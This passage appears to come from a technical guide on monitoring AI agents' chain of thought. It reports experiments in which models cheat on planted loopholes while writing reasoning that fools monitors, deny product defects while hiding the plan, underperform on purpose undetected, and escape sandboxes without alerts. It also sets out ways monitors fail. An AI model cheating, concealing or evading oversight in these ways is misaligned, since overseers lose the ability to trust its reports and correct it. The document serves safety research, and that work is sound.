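Real monitors do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two sources. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the agent's actions from its reasoning, as in the earlier case of a monitor that can't read an agent's French. The name is slightly misleading, because the text does contain the information. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge those actions correctly even when it has predicted them. For example, it might predict that the program will return stored answers for certain dates but not classify that as cheating.

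If the information gap and the elicitation error, both measured in nats, add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. For example, an information gap of 0.003 and an elicitation error of 0.002 could together lower the monitor's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

A better monitor can reduce both errors. To narrow the information gap, the developer can choose a monitor that better predicts this agent's behaviour, or train the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and subsequent actions. In theory, using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the gap. To reduce elicitation error, the developer can use a more capable monitor, allow more computation per verdict or ask a clearer question. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at encoding hidden meanings in their reasoning.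 Neither remedy helps with information that the agent left out, which lowers the accuracy of even the best possible monitor.

### What economists know about cheap words

Economists studied a similar problem decades before language models. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender's message does not directly affect either one's payoff, which is now called cheap talk. When the two want different things, the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies. Communication can become more precise as their preferences become more alike.

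In a standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action slightly higher. If the difference is 0.05, the sender can credibly distinguish at most three ranges, roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing.

An agent that earns reward for changing a test, and loses reward for admitting it, has preferences directly opposed to the monitor's. The theory of cheap talk is therefore another reason for the developer to repair the task. If the tests no longer reward cheating, the agent has much less reason to mislead anyone.

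Another remedy is to require something that is harder for a dishonest agent to supply. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how this can work when an employer can't observe how productive applicants are. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A given amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group stays out if $2-y^*<1$, and the more productive group gets the education if $2-y^*/2>1$. Both hold when

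$$1<y^*<2$$

so education separates the groups, even though in this example it teaches them nothing. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for the more productive group. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice.

Writing a bland justification takes an agent about the same effort whether it repaired the code or changed the test. A developer could also ask the agent to submit the correct results for 50 new dates. An agent that repaired the function can run it to get them, while one that changed the test has to work out the results some other way. In the reward comparison, this requirement would have to lower the reward for cheating by at least 0.55 more than it lowers the reward for honest work, on top of the 0.10 already lost through concealment. Asking for more than necessary is wasteful. In Spence's example, raising $y^*$ within the range makes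 the productive group worse off and doesn't affect the others.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) covers the cases between lies that cost the sender nothing and lies too costly to tell. As the cost of lying approaches zero, messages become extremely exaggerated and reveal little. As it becomes very large, senders come close to telling the truth. One source of such a cost is a random audit with a penalty, as in tax collection.

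Audits can make good use of an expensive check. Suppose the developer examines 12% of all attempts closely enough to identify every cheat, and deducts 5 for each concealed one. Concealed cheating then loses another 0.60 on average and earns 0.25, less than the 0.30 for honest work. Unlike a large penalty on flags, this doesn't punish honest agents for odd wording, provided the audit is reliable. If the developer can easily afford to run the check on every attempt, it should do that instead.

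Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, asked how to design a classifier that has to use evidence people can change. In their model, a Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant then decides whether to alter the input. Acceptance raises the Contestant's payoff by 2 compared with rejection, so the Contestant alters the input only if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 2. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, the Contestant may deserve acceptance, like a good student applying to a school.

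Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if their true score is above 5, faking each extra point takes 1 unit of effort, and acceptance is worth 2 units of effort to them. With the threshold at 5, anyone above 3 can get in. The Jury should set it at 7, which only applicants above 5 can reach with less than 2 units. If faking a point takes only 0.1 units, the threshold has to rise by 20 points, which may put it above the highest possible score. Raising the threshold doesn't work for an agent's wording, because changing the wording takes almost no effort.

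Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure, such as when they depend only on the Contestant's final state. For costs in general, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a classifier that small changes can't improve, is hard to find in general. Rough cost estimates can still be useful. On real review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming, even with substantially wrong cost estimates.

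### Habits that a reward comparison misses

The reward comparison assumes the agent will end up with whichever strategy earns the most reward, but training may stop before it changes the agent's habits. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, although it expects this could change. A model that habitually reasons in the open may keep doing so long after concealment would have earned more reward, particularly if it rarely tries anything else.

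Some models need help even to discover the cheat. Before training on programming problems, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned their model on examples of cheating so that it would try both honest and dishonest solutions. For mathematics, they put hints about the loophole in the prompt. These were small, older models, and a stronger one may need no help to find the cheat or disguise it. But training can't reward a strategy that the model never tries, even if that strategy would score highly.

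Habits can also make a monitor fail when the comparison predicts no concealment. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions, without penalising anything in the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. By the end of training, the models hacked the reward 87% of the time, averaged over three tasks, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

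These models had nothing to gain by hiding what they were doing. In the word-limit task, their reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, but they then wrote answers up to three times too long. The researchers attribute this to models reasoning mainly about what the prompt asks, even while training teaches them to do something else. Adding a description of the actual reward to the training prompts improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The rewards were stranger than most real mistakes in reward design, since the one for coding went only to programs that failed at least one test. Even so, the lack of an incentive to hide cheats doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch 95% of them.

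Rewarding the output can also change the reasoning in a way the comparison leaves out. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding these answers can therefore reinforce harmless-looking reasoning, even if no grader reads it.

The numbers in the comparison also change during training. If the honest success rate climbs from 30% to 90% before the agent learns to conceal, honest work becomes the best strategy and the incentive to conceal disappears. If the agent learns to conceal first, it may then make few honest attempts and have little chance to improve at them. A developer can make the first outcome more likely by starting with tasks the agent can usually solve honestly, and by periodically remeasuring the honest success rate and the flag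 rate for known cheats.

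## Experiments that trained models against a monitor

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that strong training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can hide misbehaviour without removing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and Anwar and colleagues both build on this result. Later experiments have measured how badly the monitor fails, and tested whether it can fail without being part of the reward and whether more training can repair the damage.

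### Three tasks with a planted loophole

In a study first published in February 2026 and revised that October, Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks, each with a loophole.

The coding task used short Python problems for beginners. The model saw two tests for each problem and earned a reward of 1 if its program passed both. A program counted as a cheat if it passed these tests but failed a third, hidden one. This definition also counts some honest mistakes as cheating, so we shouldn't expect the measured cheating rate to reach zero.

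The mathematics task used hard problems with a faulty checker that accepted either the right answer or any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, so it could cheat by writing a trivial statement unrelated to the original. There is no exact test for whether a translation is faithful, so the researchers used a language model to judge faithfulness.

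The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The monitor was a model of the same size that read the problem and the chain of thought but not the output. In the coding task, it added 1 to the reward if it detected no cheating and subtracted 1 if it did. Training lasted 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and the table gives averages over the last 100.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating rate | True pass rate |
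|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Visible tests | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Coding | Visible tests and monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Mathematics | Faulty checker | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Faulty checker and monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Lean | Compiler | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean | Compiler and monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Adding the monitor to the reward made it less accurate in every task. Cheating fell somewhat in the coding task, hardly fell in mathematics, and increased in Lean.

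Accuracy is hard to interpret without the cheating rate. If a share *h* of outputs are cheats, and *t* and *f* are the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates, then

$$\text{accuracy}=h\,t+(1-h)(1-f)$$

In the coding task with the monitor reward, 28% of outputs were not cheats, so a monitor that flagged nothing would also have been right 28% of the time. In the mathematics task, almost every output was a cheat, so accuracy is close to the true-positive rate. By the formula, that rate was about 32% without the monitor reward and 3–7% with it. In Lean, it was at most 19% without the monitor reward and at most 1% with it.

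### Why cheating fell and then came back

In the coding task, cheating fell for about the first 400 steps, so the training would have looked successful to a developer who stopped there. Cheating returned once the model had learned to write reasons that fooled the monitor.

The rewards probably explain this sequence. A flagged cheat gained 1 from the tests and lost 1 to the monitor, for a total of 0. An honest attempt that the monitor passed received 1 from the monitor and passed the tests roughly 70–80% of the time, so it received 1.7 to 1.8 on average. A concealed cheat received the full 2. Switching from open cheating to honest work therefore raised the reward a lot, while concealing the cheating raised it only slightly more and took the model longer to find. Concealment also had little effect on the model's performance, because it could solve 68% of the problems without a chain of thought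 and 69% with one.

### Concealment with no monitor in the reward

The mathematics and Lean models concealed their cheating even when the reward did not include the monitor's score. Their reasoning looked genuine and included correct intermediate steps, but the models then exploited the loophole in their output. Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons will stay informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers the explanation that rewarding the output can also shape the reasoning before it.

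The coding model did not conceal its cheating in this way, and the monitor probably caught 92–97% of its cheats. This may be partly because the monitor's instructions listed the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating, so the model couldn't pass just by leaving things out. When Anwar and colleagues removed this criterion in runs with a smaller model, the monitor raised fewer false alarms but missed more cheats.

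Ratings of how complete the reasoning looked did not reveal that the monitor was failing. Anwar and colleagues had a language model rate coverage, Emmons and colleagues' measure of completeness, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the mathematics task, adding the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, but the model still cheated 97% of the time and the monitor caught almost none of it. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout.

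### Rewarding reasons that predict the output

The remedy that Anwar and colleagues propose rewards the model when its reasoning makes its own output easier to predict. It works as follows.

1. The model makes 16 attempts at the same problem, each with its own reasoning and output.
2. For each output, the training program computes how likely the model was to produce it after the reasoning that actually came before it.
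3. It then computes how likely the same output would have been after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning, and takes the average.
4. The attempt earns a larger reward the more the first probability exceeds the average.

For attempt *i*, with prompt *x*, reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)$$

This estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. The program divides the estimate by the output's length so that long outputs have no advantage, then multiplies it by a constant and caps the result.

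Suppose the agent with the date bug makes four attempts and changes the test in one of them. If its reasoning in that attempt states the plan, the edit might have a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning and 0.04 given the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.23, and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.23), or about 1.25. If all four attempts contain the same bland reasoning, the edit is equally likely after each of them, and the estimate is 0.

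The calculation needs no labels or monitor verdict. It also doesn't penalise cheating, since an openly stated cheat scores as well as an openly stated repair. In this experiment, that penalty came from the monitor. A model that cheated openly lost the monitor's reward, one that hid its cheating lost the reward for informative reasoning, and one that made an honest attempt could earn both.

For comparison, Anwar and colleagues trained other models with the true labels, giving them a reward of 1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and -1 when it was wrong.

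| Task | Added to the task and monitor rewards | Monitor accuracy | Cheating rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Informative reasoning | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Coding | True labels | 94% | 5% | 79% |
| Mathematics | Informative reasoning | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Mathematics | True labels | 94% | 1% | 26% |
| Lean | Informative reasoning | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Lean | True labels | 81% | 6% | 32% |

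Rewarding informative reasoning removed most of the cheating in all three tasks. Models trained with true labels did more correct work than those trained without them, and cheated much less in Lean. But a developer who has true labels could correct the task reward instead. When Anwar and colleagues did that, cheating ended at 7% in coding, 3% in mathematics and 7% in Lean, about as low as with the labelled monitor. The label-free reward is therefore most useful for tasks whose results the developer can't check reliably.

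The high accuracies in this table don't show that the monitor would catch the remaining cheats. In the coding task, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88% of the time, about the same as the real one. In Lean, it would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the real monitor. The strongest evidence for the remedy is the fall in cheating, which the researchers measured without the monitor.

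The size of the reward matters. In the coding task, the reward averaged close to its cap of 0.5, while the concealing models' reasoning would have received only about 0.08. That difference of about 0.4 is larger than the advantage of 0.2 to 0.3 that concealed cheating had over honest work. This comparison explains the mathematics task less well, because the cap there was only 0.1 and cheating still never took hold. The reward may have already been shaping the reasoning before the model learned to cheat. Too large a reward can also do harm. At high settings, a 3-billion-parameter model produced degenerate outputs that failed even the visible tests.

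### Other models, other monitors and attempts to game the reward

The main result held for several other small models. Training Gemma 4, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, on the compiler and monitor rewards in Lean raised cheating from 6% to 98%. Adding the reward for informative reasoning limited cheating to 18%.

The outcome was less predictable with a different monitor. Anwar and colleagues used a Llama model to monitor the mathematics task. It initially flagged 53% of honest work, so they rewrote its instructions, which reduced that to 13%. They then trained three models against it, changing only the random seed. Two stayed mostly honest, and the third cheated on nearly every problem while the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

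Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, also found that a low suspicion score didn't show whether a model had mostly stopped cheating. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a similar coding task and penalised it for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, because the cheat was available from the start. In all three runs, which differed only in their random seed, the median suspicion score ended at zero, but the cheating rates were 16%, 88% and 94%. With that much variation, a single run would have been a poor guide to the next.

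Zhou and Tao also describe a mistake that a developer could easily repeat. One of their monitors scored the model's internal activity. Before training, they took its score at the end of the code, where it distinguished cheats from honest work fairly well. During training, the program took the score at a later point in the text. The score was close to zero from the first recorded step, and all three models ended up cheating at least 95% of the time. Testing the monitor on known cheats at that later point would probably have exposed the mistake.

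The easiest way to game a reward for informative reasoning might be to copy the output into the reasoning. In Lean, 53% of the trained model's chains of thought contained the complete output, but these copies were mostly drafts that the model sometimes corrected. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every task.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to provoke gaming in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, by describing the reward to it. When the prompt explained the mutual-information estimator and how to exploit it, 26% of chains of thought repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%. The researchers saw no meaningful rise in the estimate, although in one condition it was 26% higher than under the ordinary prompt.

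The remedy worked less well in a fourth task, in which models earned reward for solving equations while the monitor expected them to fail. In one of five runs with a small model, the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor but still scored very highly, because the estimate depends on what the model itself can infer from its reasoning and so doesn't penalise text that only the model understands. The model in that run also lost most of its ability to solve the equations.

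### Repairing a model that already conceals

The October 2026 follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tests whether the same kind of reward can repair a model after it has learned to conceal. Anwar and colleagues trained three models on the coding task with the monitor reward and chose the one that cheated most. They then trained it further, rewarding only informative reasoning and keeping to the required format, with no reward for passing tests or satisfying the monitor.

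They changed the method in two ways. Training now ignored differences among the most informative quarter of the reasoning, to concentrate on the rest. They also limited how far the model could change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward by giving familiar phrases new private meanings.

| Model | Cheating rate | True pass rate | Cheats flagged | Other work flagged |
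|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After repair without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Before the repair, the monitor flagged cheats less often than other work, so its score had not survived optimization pressure. About 75% of flagged outputs were cheats, compared with 86% of all outputs. After the repair with the limit, 78% of flagged outputs were cheats, compared with 27% of all outputs, so a flag was again useful evidence of cheating.

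Unflagged cheats fell from 85 to 17 per 100 outputs, mostly because there was less cheating. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the number unflagged would have fallen to 26. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats, so a developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

Training without the limit reduced cheating further but produced a less useful model. That model replaced many cheats with ordinary wrong answers, and the monitor flagged a fifth of its other work. The results also varied between runs. The 37.4% is an average over five repair runs, with a standard error of 7.2 points, and all five started from the same concealing model.

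Anwar and colleagues tested what the repair had changed by having the concealing model write code from the repaired model's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model solved from the same reasoning (48.2%). When the repaired model continued from the concealing model's reasoning, it solved only 10.8%. The repair had therefore mainly changed how the model reasoned, which led to better code. The result also suggests that the concealing model's reasoning influenced its code even though the monitor could learn almost nothing about the cheating from that reasoning.

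The method also worked on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned concealment from documents rather than from a reward penalty on its reasoning. Playing a customer-service agent, the model had learned from invented documents to deny known product defects, and then from documents about a monitor to keep that plan out of its reasoning. The method reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases where a defect existed, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining false denials, up from 39.5%. Denials still varied a lot from run to run.

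### The price of shorter reasoning

Developers have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning even if they never penalise its content, because generating each word costs money and takes time. In the same follow-up, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a mild length penalty. The penalty applied only when every attempt at a question was correct, and only to attempts longer than the median.

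On one set of science questions, 200 steps of this training cut the median reasoning length from 681 to 230 tokens. A language model's combined rating of coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on the main science test. On competition mathematics, the rating fell from 3.87 to 3.63, and accuracy fell from 78% to 59%.

Further training for informative reasoning recovered part of the loss and gave up part of the savings.

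| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56% | 80% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics | 24% | 73% |

A developer can therefore recover some of the lost information without restoring the full length. But these ratings measure how the reasoning reads, and the mathematics task with the faulty checker showed that such ratings can rise while a monitor fails. A developer who shortens an agent's reasoning should also test whether the monitor still catches known cheats.

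Shortening may also make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning contains. In tests, the original model followed instructions about its reasoning 3% of the time, and the model with shortened reasoning did so 9% of the time. Some of the increase arises because shorter reasoning leaves fewer chances to break an instruction, but the rate was still 6% after correcting for length. The repair did not clearly lower the rate.

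Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that letting a small model write longer responses during training made it harder to monitor. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. The paper suggests that a generous limit encourages rambling and repetition. A moderate limit during training may therefore make models easier to monitor than either a strict length penalty or no limit.

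### When ordinary training makes reasons more informative

Xiong and colleagues set out to study training that puts no pressure on the reasoning. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following tasks, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. They then planted hints in test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. They used Guan and colleagues' score, which combines the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates.

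Monitorability usually improved, mostly in the first 300 training steps. On average, the score rose by 0.17 for models trained on following instructions, 0.15 for those trained on all four kinds of task, 0.11 for mathematics and 0.06 for science. Between steps 300 and 800, it rose by another 0.09 for the models trained on all four kinds of task but fell by 0.04 for those trained on mathematics. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made it harder to monitor in some areas.

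Models that solved more problems were often no easier to monitor, so greater ability doesn't explain the improvement. The choice of tasks mattered more. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57. In a separate comparison, the smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. A developer can apply both findings without changing the reward.

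Part of the gain may be less useful than it looks. The models became easier to monitor as their answers became more uniform and they paid more attention to the prompt, rather than because their answers depended more on their reasoning. Hints are part of the prompt, so a model that pays close attention to it could do well on this test without being more open about other influences. Xiong and colleagues also edited the conclusions of the reasoning and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. This second measure mostly agreed with the first for the larger model, but agreement varied more between subjects for the smaller one.

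Monitorability can also improve early in training and then decline, so a test partway through can mislead. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) followed a model that works with images and text through 200 steps of training for safe answers. The reward rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The same monitorability score rose from 0.65 to 0.69 by about step 80, then fell to 0.39 by the end.

### Rewarding a separate report only for honesty

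OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes rewarding a model for honest confessions instead of grading its reasoning. After the model answers, a message asks it for a confession, a report that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the answer. In the date-bug example, the agent could keep its reward for passing the tests and earn more by admitting that it had changed one of them.

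This removes the conflict of interest that makes cheap talk uninformative, because an admission doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but a false denial can.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model violated an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, in which case the model failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. If it violated instructions in half of its responses, for example, it failed to confess to about 9% of the violations. According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions.

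In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions, so the model could have learned to fool the judge with either. The model learned to fool it with its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more honest. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that would convince the judge.

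Confessions could be especially useful to developers who can't see the raw chain of thought, and they worked even when the model answered without one. But they don't prevent misbehaviour, and OpenAI trained them only on a small scale. The developer also has to keep the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the answer. If the developer penalised answers because of what the model confessed, training would discourage confessions.

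### Why the results differ

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies rewards on the reasoning as aligned with the reward for the result, in conflict with it, or orthogonal to it, meaning that neither affects the other much. Conflicting rewards are the dangerous ones. For example, a model tracking coin flips needs to write down each result, and a strong length penalty pushed it into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

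The incentives clearly conflicted in the coding task with the monitor reward, because the tests rewarded cheating and the monitor punished any sign of it. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and didn't score the reasoning, so their models had no comparable reason to hide anything. OpenAI's confessions method put the conflicting goals into separate texts and rewarded each text separately. A developer can therefore learn a lot about the likely outcome by asking whether the model could get more reward by doing one thing and describing another.

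The answer to this question doesn't predict every result. The mathematics and Lean models concealed their cheating even though their reasoning wasn't penalized, and the customer-service agent learned concealment from documents alone. Chance also matters, since runs with different random seeds gave different results.

The experiments also differ from ordinary agent training, which limits what a developer can infer from their numbers. Apart from GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, the models had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial agents probably have. In the experiments on cheating, the researchers planted the loopholes and often helped the models find them, so the cheating rates don't show how often models would cheat in real work. The tasks were mostly single questions or short programs, while a coding agent may give reasons for hundreds of actions in one session.

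The experiments used few monitors, most of them small. A stronger monitor might have detected that a program didn't follow from the reasoning before it, or inferred more from a partial account.

Anwar and colleagues leave to future work the most important missing experiment for a developer considering repairing a concealing agent: training the repaired agent with the monitor reward again. The repair changes how the model reasons but not what the original training rewards. In the coding task, a concealed cheat would still earn 2 and honest work at most about 1.8. If the developer resumed that training, the model might well learn to conceal again, perhaps faster than the first time. It would be safer to correct the coding task's tests first and leave the monitor out of any later training.

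## Testing again with each new model

A monitor's results apply only to the model the developer tested, and companies often replace the model behind an agent. The next model may reveal less in its reasoning even if nobody trained it against a monitor. How much it reveals depends largely on how much of its reasoning it still needs to write down, which developers can measure.

### Why hard tasks force a model to write

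Nearly all leading models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use the output of lower layers, including their output for earlier tokens, but not the output of higher ones. To pass a result from a high layer back to a lower one, the model has to write it as a token, which it then reads like any other text. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

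Count each layer as one step. If a model has *L* layers and writes *T* tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of steps that build on one another is

$$L\,(T+1)$$

A model with 100 layers can take 100 sequential steps if it answers immediately, and about 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A task that needs 5,000 sequential steps would force the model to write at least 49 tokens before answering. Steps that don't depend on one another can run in parallel, so even a large task doesn't always force the model to write out its reasoning.

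Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this writing by default, because models learn from human text to use written reasoning much as people do. This is the strongest argument that reasons can stay informative under optimization pressure. An agent that needs a long plan to do harm has to write part of the plan where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's control, probably require such planning.

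Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could do without writing it down. This habit helps a monitor, but training can weaken it, and so can information that a monitor is reading the chain of thought. The coding model that Anwar and colleagues trained against a monitor did almost as well without a chain of thought, so the task hardly required it to write anything informative.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the difference between necessity and habit. In one, OpenAI had Astra covertly solve mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens while it worked on a software task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions, and was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, always detected this.

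In the other test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack until the prompt mentioned that it was present. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor's true-positive rate fell substantially. Some of the successful attacks came with no written reasoning at all, so Astra had earlier written out its reasoning by habit, not because it needed to.

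Even when a task forces a model to write, the text may leave out the incriminating part, as it left out the patient's sex in the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning, such as the test edit in the date-bug example.

The argument also depends on the model's architecture. A looped transformer passes text through the same layers more than once, so a model with 100 layers and two passes can take 200 steps before it has to write anything. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Astra reportedly uses this design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the argument still applies to them. It would not apply to a model that did all its reasoning in internal numbers,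 which might never need to write its thoughts down.

### Two measures to repeat for each model

A developer can measure how hard a problem the model can solve without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute does this with competition mathematics. It has the model answer immediately and finds the difficulty, measured by the time a strong student would need, at which the model solves half the problems. Each answer should be a single number, because the model could work through the problem in a longer answer.

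Developers who rent a model may be unable to run this test. OpenAI can switch off Astra's reasoning internally but doesn't plan to give customers that setting, so they have to rely on published figures.

The other useful measure is how well the model can keep chosen content out of its reasoning when asked. OpenAI tests this with CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words or writing only in lowercase. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

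Comparisons should use reasoning of similar length, because control gets harder as the text gets longer. If the chance of a slip in any 1,000 words is *q*, and slips are independent, the chance of none in *n* thousand words is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A model that has a 5% chance of slipping in every 1,000 words has a 21% chance of getting through 30,000 words without slipping. If the next model's chance of slipping is 1% per 1,000 words, its chance of getting through 30,000 words rises to 74%. The two models would look almost the same over 1,000 words, with success rates of 95% and 99%, so a developer whose agent reasons at length should test it at that length.

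The two measures indicate how much protection monitoring would still provide if the model had a reason to hide something. They aren't detection rates, because a model with high silent ability may still think aloud from habit, and a model with good control over its written reasoning may never use that control to deceive anyone. A model that scores high on both is the greatest concern, since it can do more without writing out its reasoning and can choose what to write instead.

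### The AI Security Institute's results

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) warned that the conditions that make AI oversight possible would probably weaken unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had tested new models before release and found many of these conditions weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (Phoenix, a Chinese news site, 2026) reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, this test doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

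The Institute also tested whether agents could escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, and the model refused in 64% of its episodes overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all episodes there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

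The Institute concluded that monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

Astra's system card compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in separate tests by the Institute and OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written reasoning (Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
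| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Followed such instructions in 750–1,250 tokens of reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate underperformance caught from the chain of thought, with the model told to evade detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The two control tests gave very different percentages for the same models, so a developer should compare models only within one test. In both tests, though, Astra controlled its reasoning far better than Sol. The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. OpenAI told the models to answer some wrongly on purpose, then counted how often a monitor could detect this from their reasoning.

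### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's November study examined how four parts of a model's development affect these measures. One was pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning. Researchers measure its success by perplexity. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

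OpenAI found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps, as do some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. One plausible explanation for the finding is that human text often gives a result without the working, so a model predicts the text better if it can work out the result without writing out the steps.

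draganover also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and silent ability, and urges all leading companies to publish the relationship for their models. Such figures would give developers an early warning, since a company knows a base model's perplexity before it trains the model to act as an agent.

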